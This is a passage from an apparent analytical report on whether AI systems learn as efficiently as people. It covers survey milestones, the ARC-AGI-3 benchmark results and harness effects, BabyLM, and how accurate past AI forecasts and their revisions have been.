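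Grace was judging another milestone from the 2016 survey, which requires a machine to beat professional testers at all Atari games but doesn't limit practice. In March 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 program had beaten the human baseline at all 57 games. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. Machines had probably mastered Atari games by 2020, but whether they can do so with 20 minutes of practice is still an open question, which shows how much the limit on practice adds to the difficulty.

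The closest experiment to a direct test came in 2021, when Pedro Tsividis and colleagues tested a program called EMPA on 90 simple Atari-style games. It learned them within minutes, about as efficiently as people did. EMPA started with general concepts of objects, agents and physics, and worked out each game's rules by generating small programs that could explain what happened. Its designers also gave it a list of the objects on the screen, so it didn't have to recognise them in a picture.

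EMPA had no knowledge of any particular game, as the milestone requires, but the games weren't real Atari games, and the list of objects removed much of the work. The result fits Lake and his co-authors' explanation of why people learn games quickly, but is much weaker evidence that machines can acquire those general ideas themselves.

A large language model with vision may have learned similar ideas in training, but its training data probably also included descriptions of most Atari games. If it played well after 20 minutes, a strict judge could say that it had broken the rule against game-specific knowledge.

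### Go

The Go milestone allows about 50,000 games, and the best-known programs used far more. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In 2019 David Wu's KataGo reached a superhuman level with far less computing than AlphaGo Zero, but it still needed about 4.2 million games, 84 times the limit.

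Even when it learned from people's games, the original AlphaGo needed more games than Lee had played. DeepMind trained its first network on about 160,000 games between strong amateurs, more than three times Lee's total, and the program also needed self-play to beat him.

Wu and DeepMind wanted strong programs and had no reason to stay below 50,000 games, since a computer can easily play another game against itself. Their figures therefore don't show how few games would be enough. A developer trying to stay within the limit could use EfficientZero's method of going back over old experience as the program improves, which lets it learn more each time. The milestone counts only games, so hours of analysis between them wouldn't count toward the limit, just as they don't for a professional player. But the number of games would have to fall very far, and neither program's results come close to showing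 that this is possible.

### One picture, or a new set of classes

In 2015, before the surveys, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known direct comparison of people and machines learning from one image. They showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, and the researchers' program 3.3%. The program had learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to draw characters, and its designers had built in the idea that a character consists of pen strokes.

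It was therefore a fair test of learning from one example, and the earlier experience was stated. But a character on a white background is much easier to recognise than an animal half hidden in a river. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey put the milestone eight years away, although this result had already appeared.

Today's image models can match a photograph to other pictures of the same thing, and they may well be good enough to pass the test. But it is hard to show that the object is new to them, because they have trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, which certainly include the platypus in AI Impacts' example. A fair test would need objects that appear nowhere in the training data, perhaps invented ones, and ordinary people's scores on the same photographs. The character experiment met both requirements, but its task was much easier.

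The grouping milestone is less demanding, because it has no human comparison. In 2022 Sagar Vaze and colleagues trained a system on labelled photographs from 50 classes, then had it sort a mixed collection that included 50 more classes it had no labels for. It put about two-thirds of the pictures from the new classes in the right group, and later systems have done better. The survey question requires the machine to group such images correctly but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. If two-thirds is accurate enough, researchers met the milestone in 2022, three years before the median date in that year's survey.

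Vaze and colleagues started from a network already trained, without labels, on a large image collection that included the classes they later treated as new. The network had therefore already learned from images of those classes, although it had never been given their names.

### Translating from one book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to translate Kalamang using one grammar book, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a reference translation.

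| Direction | Best model, 2023 | A person who studied the same materials |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

The following year, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 model, given the whole book in its input, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as that person. The milestone concerns translation in the other direction, into English, so this result doesn't show that it has been met.

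A grammar book also differs from the bilingual document that the survey describes because it explains the rules in English. In 2024, however, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its translated examples and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the examples. The models were therefore learning mostly from the kind of material that the milestone allows.

The human standard is a bigger obstacle, because a team of experts would probably do better than one person working from a book. But the survey's task is easier than translating ordinary Kalamang sentences, because the bilingual document is guaranteed to contain every word. The experiments suggest the milestone is within reach, but they don't show that anyone has met it.

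### ARC-AGI-3: scoring a first encounter

In the other experiments, researchers can't easily be sure that a task is new to a model with a large training set. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tried to solve this by making its own games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and keeping most of them secret. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and use only the kinds of knowledge on Chollet's list of what people are born with. They are also turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

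Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. Each level's score is (h/a)², where h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, and a is the system's number of actions. A system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. A cap limits how much a lucky shortcut can count. (The printed formula caps h/a at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%.) Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 for the first level to 5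 for the last in a five-level game.

Suppose a system completes four of five levels:

| Level | Human actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.12, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 41%. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so that a system can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. In official tests the scorers stop a run once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

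### From half a percent to nearly everything

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes each frame to the model and carries out its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes for its next turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 percentage points higher than its score at maximum effort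 in the Standard harness.

| Date (2026) | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official test | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The July figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figure from a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Headlines that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% exaggerated the improvement, because only Astra had the adapter. Without it, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large change for about two months.

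It isn't obvious which harness gives the fairer comparison with people. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap they don't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) made this argument about the earlier model in July. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes. The adapter seems closer to the conditions people play under, which matters for estimating how quickly a system can learn, but the Standard harness is better for comparing companies.

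At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. The benchmark's designers had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more actions than people.

Astra's notes partly show how it does this. They use a compact notation of its own invention for object positions, inferred rules and planned moves. All of this is in-context learning, and it is expensive. The cost of the 99.9% run averaged about $340 a game over the 55 games in the semi-private test set. The organisers paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they completed.

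### Fast learning, or good preparation?

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. They are closely related, but the number of actions also depends on how well a player carries out a plan. Suppose a level takes at least 10 moves to solve. A person uses 22 moves, 8 to work out the rules and 14 on a clumsy solution. A machine uses 20, 10 to work out the rules and 10 on a perfect solution. The machine gets the better score, although it needed more experience to understand the game. Computers are good at planning once they know the rules, so some of Astra's advantage over people may come from planning rather than learning.

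The score also doesn't account for anything learned before the first move. The designers limited the knowledge that the games require, but they can't control what developers train their models on. A developer could generate thousands of similar games, train a model on them and get a high score without making the model better at learning in general. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting.

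The earlier ARC puzzles give some basis for the concern. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model named the colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones, so memorised solutions are useless, but a model could still have practised the general type of game. Nothing published about Astra shows how much of that practice it had.

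A competition for small systems gives some idea of how much special preparation can raise scores. Entrants must run openly available models on one graphics chip for nine hours, without internet access, and play games they have never seen. At the end of June, the leading entry was ARC Prize's first milestone winner, The Duck, which was built by the company Tufa Labs and scored 1.21%. In December, according to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. If the report is right, a small model in a system built for this benchmark scored higher than Astra did on the Standard harness, though the two were tested on different sets of secret games. Few people would conclude from these scores that the small model learns better than Astra.

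Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, describes an intermediate entry that scored 16.53% and attributes its improvement to a program that converts each frame into a list of objects and their spatial relations before the model sees it. In a small experiment, he had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the opening level of one game with different descriptions of the screen. People take about 10 actions to finish this level. The model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when given the grid as raw numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 with a picture, a description of the objects and the ability to write code.

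Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little. But the experiment suggests that some models did badly in early 2026 because they couldn't make out the board, and that they would otherwise have learned the rules quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that perception was not the limiting factor, because the same models could solve some games with a hand-built strategy. However, those strategies may have made up for poor perception. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one game and made no difference in another. If Banwait is even partly right, the rise from 0.50% overstates how much faster models became at learning.

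The survey's random-game milestone allows a machine to train on other games, so practice at similar ones would not disqualify Astra. But ARC-AGI-3 covers too narrow a range of skills to show that the milestone has been met. A randomly chosen computer game might require quick reactions, reading or finding one's way around a three-dimensional world, and ARC-AGI-3 requires none of these. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

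The result is strong evidence that a trained model can work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world from about as little experience as a person needs. It supports Hinton's claim about pre-trained models much better than GPT-3's results did, because recalling a task from the training text can't explain the new result. It doesn't show how much training came first, or whether Astra remembers any of the games afterwards.

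### Language from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests that earlier stage by limiting the number of words used in pre-training. The main track has a limit of 100 million words, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes a smaller track with a limit of 10 million. At the rates Warstadt and colleagues give, a child would take between 17 months and five years to hear 10 million words, and at least 14 years to hear 100 million.

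The models start with no knowledge of language, but the text they learn from isn't quite what a child hears. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first edition's collections was of a kind that a child might plausibly encounter. Much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. For the 2025 contest, the organisers stopped entrants from training a model on the same text more than ten times, which made it harder to use more computing to make up for limited data.

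The main grammar test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. GPT-BERT, the winning design of 2024, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on 100 million words, it chose correctly about 86% of the time, and with 10 million it still did so about 81% of the time. Individual people agree with the expected answer about 89% of the time, so on this narrow test, a model trained on about as many words as a child encounters is nearly as good as an adult.

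GPT-BERT did far worse on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world that checks whether a model can tell a plausible situation from an implausible one. It scored about 58% after training on 100 million words, compared with 50% for guessing and around 95% for people. Small models trained on text seem to learn which sentences are grammatical long before they learn what those sentences imply. Children can also learn by other means, such as seeing a full cup spill when it tips over. The contest has tried to give models some visual information in a track that adds pictures, but no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models in 2024.

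Cotra had said that good language performance from a lifetime's worth of words would change her mind. BabyLM models have achieved this for grammar but not for meaning, and nearly all the results so far are for English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese, which will test whether methods tuned on English are as efficient for other languages.

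## How accurate the forecasts and their revisions have been

Nobody can yet score the best-known forecasts, because most of their dates are still in the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes this point about AGI and adds that a forecaster who does well on short-term questions may do badly on long-term ones. Researchers have therefore scored forecasts of narrower events and old predictions whose dates have passed.

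Forecasters have mostly predicted that broad abilities such as writing and mathematics would arrive later than they did, especially since 2021. In 2016, researchers may have expected efficient learning too early, but this rests on only three or four milestones and depends heavily on who judges whether they were met.

### Predictions from before the surveys

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the date given a 50% chance if there was one and the midpoint if the prediction was a range. The predictions often differed from each other by 50 years. A third of those labelled expert (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like those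 of non-experts, and like 15 older predictions that had already failed.

The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only predictions for dates before 2012 could have failed by then. The failed group therefore could not include recent predictions of a long wait.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data set had no column for expertise. The two researchers had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which is a fact about the argument and not the person. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown:

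| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do seem to differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeated the original conclusion in 2026 without the correction.

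The data also do not support the joke that AI researchers expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which uses a cleaned version of the same data, likewise found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the wait they predicted.

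AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, all with waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of all six falling below the median by luck is 1.6% (one half to the sixth power). If predicted waits stay the same for decades, people may be paying little attention to evidence, but a constant wait can also be reasonable, as a later example shows.

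In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts expected these predictions to be too early. It estimated that median dates were about two decades earlier because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and less than a decade earlier because early dates are more likely to be published. Since then, when predictions about broad abilities have been wrong, they have mostly been too late.

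### Scoring the 2016 survey

In February 2023, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities scored the 2016 AI Impacts survey's forecasts for 32 milestones, using the years by which the median respondent gave each a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being met. The researcher judged that AI had publicly met ten of the milestones, compared with the roughly nine that the forecasts implied.

The researcher also calculated a Brier score, which is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. The first published score was 0.19, but it changed after readers persuaded the researcher to revise the verdicts on two milestones, playing *StarCraft* and explaining an AI's moves in a game.

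The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every forecast wait had been one and a half times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been two-thirds as long. So the respondents as a group were neither much too hopeful nor much too cautious.

But 0.21 is not an impressive score. Someone who knew that AI would meet ten of the 32 milestones, but not which ones, could have scored the same by giving each a 31% chance. The respondents did have some idea which tasks would be solved first. When the researcher shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, although the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The scoring method also puts the respondents at a slight disadvantage because it rounds their probabilities down. A milestone with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten counts as 10% until the tenth year.

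Alexander graded the same survey in June 2023 and also found no overall bias. By his count, AI reached six milestones sooner than the median date and six later or not yet, though his table appears to list seven in the late group. The only result outside the respondents' 90% range was for the video game *Angry Birds*, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

### The 2022 survey

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found that AI had reached nine milestones before the respondents' median dates and none after. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. The survey closed about three months before the release of ChatGPT, which his panel judged to have met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

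The count of nine to none exaggerates the bias, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and no milestone could have been late by June 2023. The eight surprises are better evidence of bias. If events that respondents gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time, only about three of the 32 milestones should have come before their 10% dates, and it should have taken years for all three to do so.

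Three of the nine milestones had already been reached before the survey. The program Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but respondents expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. AI had also written simple sorting programs and grouped images from unseen classes in 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025. Alexander wondered whether they had assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder. The ChatGPT milestones count against this explanation, because no AI had reached them before the survey and respondents expected them to take just as long.

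The respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. Alexander calculated a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual orders. The respondents expected AI to reach the *Angry Birds* milestone first, but it still had not done so in June 2023.

### How much depends on the grader

Alexander's table for 2016 lists transcribing speech and making a video of a scene from a new angle as things AI had already learned to do, but the table for 2022 lists both as not yet achieved. Counting both would raise the number of early arrivals from nine to eleven.

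Graders also have to decide what an AI system may have learned beforehand. One milestone is to write a sorting program when "given only" a description of the task and a few examples. OpenAI's Codex could do this, but it had trained on public code containing many such programs. The Rethink Priorities researcher counted it anyway, reasoning that "given" refers to what the system receives with the request, not to its training data. A colleague who helped with the grading thought language models should not count for the sorting milestones. Under a strict reading, an ordinary programming milestone could therefore become a test of efficient learning.

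Graders also disagree about whether machines have mastered all Atari games. Grace had judged this probably feasible six years before the 2016 median, but both later graders marked it as not achieved. Alexander's table describes the opponents as "the best human Atari players", who are harder to beat than the professional game testers specified in the survey.

### Platforms, tournaments and benchmarks

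The survey respondents knew AI, but most had no forecasting experience. Experienced forecasters have also tended to predict that progress on AI benchmarks would come later than it did.

Vasco Grilo analysed 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. He compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). According to Alexander, Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points over all questions but by only 0.88 on those about AI. Alexander describes the advantage on AI questions as about half the overall advantage, though it is 70%. The AI questions may also have been harder, and 56 is a small sample.

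In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts, and three years later it checked their forecasts of four AI results. These were scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and a gold-medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved it in July 2025.

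In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluated similar forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience in AI.

| Benchmark | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
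| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
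| OSWorld (using a computer) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

Seven of the nine results were above the forecast, two of them only slightly. Steinhardt's forecasters had not expected a score of 50% on MATH until 2025. The 2025 forecasts were closer, perhaps because many forecasters had seen the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

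The 2025 group did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks the weapons forecast was too low mainly because forecasters underestimated how much language models could help a novice in biology.

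People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. One year's accuracy therefore does little to help choose between their long-term dates. None of these benchmarks limits how much data a system may learn from, so the results don't directly test forecasts of efficient learning.

### Broad abilities and efficient learning

The six survey milestones discussed earlier are the main evidence on how accurate forecasts of efficient learning have been. The Rethink Priorities researcher published the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for every milestone, so we can score the six separately.

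Drawing a straight line between each pair of dates gives a rough probability that each milestone would be met by the researcher's cut-off. By that estimate, respondents expected AI to have met 1.9 of the six learning milestones, but it had met only one, the grouping of unseen classes. They expected it to have met 7.3 of the other 26, and it had met nine. Progress was slower than forecast on the learning milestones and faster on the others as a group, but chance could easily explain both differences. Even if the milestones were independent, the typical random error would be about 1.0 for the six and 2.0 for the rest.

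The respondents' Brier score was much better for the six learning milestones (0.09) than for the others (0.24), because they had given most of the six low probabilities and most of the six hadn't happened. But the dates of several milestones were close to the cut-off, and the score has since become worse. Respondents had given two milestones, grouping unseen classes and beating novices at Atari after 20 minutes, a 90% chance each of being met by mid-2026, ten years after the survey. If grouping is still the only one of the six that AI has met, the score is now 0.26. Counting the Atari milestone as met too would halve it to 0.13.

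The next table compares the median dates for the six with the experiments described in the previous section. A milestone counts as unmet if no experiment has shown it.

| Milestone | 2016 median | Error | 2022 median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari after 20 minutes | 2021 | At least 5 years too early | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Random game within ten minutes | 2026 | About right if ARC-AGI-3 counts, otherwise too early | 2032 | 6 years too late if ARC-AGI-3 counts, otherwise not yet due |
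| Go with a human's number of games | 2024.5 | At least 2 years too early | 2032 | Not yet due |
| Object seen once | 2024 | At least 2 years too early | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Unseen classes | 2020.5 | About right | 2025 | 3 or 4 years too late |
| Translation from one document | 2036 | Not yet due | 2032 | Not yet due |

In 2016, researchers expected three of the six milestones too early, or four on a strict reading of the random-game milestone. None of the 2022 survey's forecasts has yet proved too early. Only one of its six dates has passed, the one for grouping unseen classes, and that forecast was too late.

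The 2016 dates for broad abilities were not consistently too late either. All six milestones that Alexander found had come earlier than forecast were outside the learning group, but so were most of the late ones. Some of the larger errors have appeared since. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. The model wasn't tested under exam conditions and the problems had been public for a year, but an error of about 25 years is far larger than any in the table above.

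The two Atari milestones are the most directly comparable because they involve the same games. In 2016 respondents expected AI with 20 minutes of practice to beat novices five years before AI with unlimited practice beat professional testers. They apparently thought a limit on practice was a smaller obstacle than a stronger opponent. If Grace is right, they were probably wrong, but the other graders rejected Grace's verdict, and only about 40 people answered the question about professional testers.

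One of two other explanations for the late learning milestones is that three of them are games. The Rethink Priorities researcher observed that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. Seven of the 26 milestones outside the learning group involve games or physical tasks. By the same straight-line estimate, respondents expected AI to have met 3.2 of these seven by February 2023, but it had met only one, poker. So games and physical tasks came late even when the milestone didn't limit how much the AI could practice.

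The other explanation is that nobody tried. Survey respondents forecast when a task would be feasible, but graders can usually check only whether someone has done it. The researcher considered four unmet milestones that laboratories had little reason to attempt: *Angry Birds*, folding laundry, 20-minute Atari and Go with few games. The researcher guessed that laboratories would have had a 40 to 50% chance of achieving two of the four by early 2023 if they had started a year earlier. The Atari and Go milestones are about learning, and they account for two of the three clear errors in the table.

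Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people extrapolate from what AI can already do, which works for tasks it does at least passably but fails for tasks it can't do at all. This would explain why forecasts of broad abilities tend to be too late. For example, a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could and couldn't do did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

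This does not explain why forecasts of learning milestones might be too early, since AI couldn't do most of those in 2016 either. Another part of Erdil's argument fits them better. He expects AI to match people first on tasks where it has much more data than they do and where evolution has given people less of an advantage. A milestone that limits the data AI can use removes its data advantage.

Erdil also makes a forecast close to one of efficient learning. He thinks developers now have as much computing power and data as a human upbringing provides, and lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take more computation than people have already used, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, but no more than 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in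 computation by 2030 gives a roughly 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, and adds that AI could reach human level sooner with a worse algorithm and more computing power.

### What a receding date shows

The forecast date for playing a random game moved from 2026 in the 2016 survey to 2032 in the 2022 survey. A consistent forecaster could have given both answers, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were putting off a prediction that wasn't coming true.

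Suppose a forecaster thinks that each year, if machines still can't do this, there is a 6.7% chance that they will learn to. The chance of ten years passing without success is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 50%, so in 2016 the forecaster's median date is 2026. If machines still can't do it in 2022, and the forecaster still puts the yearly chance at 6.7%, the median is still ten years away, at 2032. This is the same shift as in the survey.

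How much a forecast date drifts depends on what the forecaster believes about the problem. If researchers are making steady progress through a known list of problems, the yearly chance of success should rise as they approach the end, and the date should move by less than a year for each year that passes. The date can also move by more than a year per year. A forecaster might think a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The median wait is then about 8.4 years. After six years without a solution, the probability that the problem is hard has risen to 77%, and the median wait is almost 22 years. Correct reasoning has moved the forecast date 19 years later in six years.

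Alexander's ideal is a predicted date that stays the same unless new information arrives. The survey's median drifted 3 years in six, which he places halfway between that ideal and simple procrastination. The ideal is a little too strict, because the absence of an event is itself information, and a forecaster who ignored it would eventually be predicting dates in the past.

Moving a forecast later is a mistake if the event has already happened or if the evidence suggests it will come sooner. Respondents made the first mistake with unseen classes, moving their median from 2020.5 to 2025 after the milestone had been met. Whether they made the second with the random game is debatable. By 2022 the EMPA program had learned simple games within minutes, but only with help from its designers, so a respondent could reasonably have kept the same yearly chance of success and moved the date later. Even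 so, the 2032 forecast was six years too late if ARC-AGI-3 counts as meeting the milestone.

A constant wait also doesn't show that respondents reasoned this way. Alexander suggests that people choose a wait that sounds right for a problem of a certain difficulty. The science writer Charles Platt observed that forecasters always seem to put advanced AI about 30 years away, which is soon enough to be interesting and late enough to be safe. Someone who says "ten years" whenever a problem sounds fairly hard will give the same two answers as the consistent forecaster.

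Asking the same people again would help separate the two explanations, since they could say what had changed their minds. In a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results*, a member of Baobao Zhang's team says that the people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 received the same questions each time, including those on milestones. If this small group had assumed a constant yearly chance of HLMI, their date for it would have moved by three years, but Zhang and colleagues found that it moved by 14.

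### Testing for excessive revision

A forecaster may also change their mind too often. Economists can test for this even if nobody knows what the right forecast would have been.

A rational forecaster who expects to give a higher probability tomorrow would raise it today, so the expected change in a rational forecast is always zero. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this to derive a test of whether forecasters revise rationally. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. This is highest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.

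The proof takes one line. If the probability changes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average of q is p, so the average of the right-hand side is zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and a forecast of the chance that both will be heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

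A forecaster's probability that machines will learn as efficiently as people by 2035 might go from 0.3 to 0.6, down to 0.35 and up to 0.7. The changes are 0.3, −0.25 and 0.35, and their squares add up to 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.1225 = 0.275. The uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at the start and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at the end, so after three large revisions the forecaster is no more certain of the answer.

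A single path like this proves very little. The forecaster may have received three important pieces of news that happened to conflict. The rule is only that total movement should average 0.21 by the time the outcome is known. Since movement can't be negative, it can exceed 20 times its average, or 4.2, at most 5% of the time, and 0.275 is far below that. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the same reasoning gives a limit of 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove a stricter limit of 2.69 and suspect from simulations that the true one is near 1.31. The forecaster's 0.275 is well below even 1.31. No single path can show that someone has changed their mind too little.

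The test becomes useful when there are many paths to average. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about 11 forecasters like this one. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal after they removed very rapid price changes.

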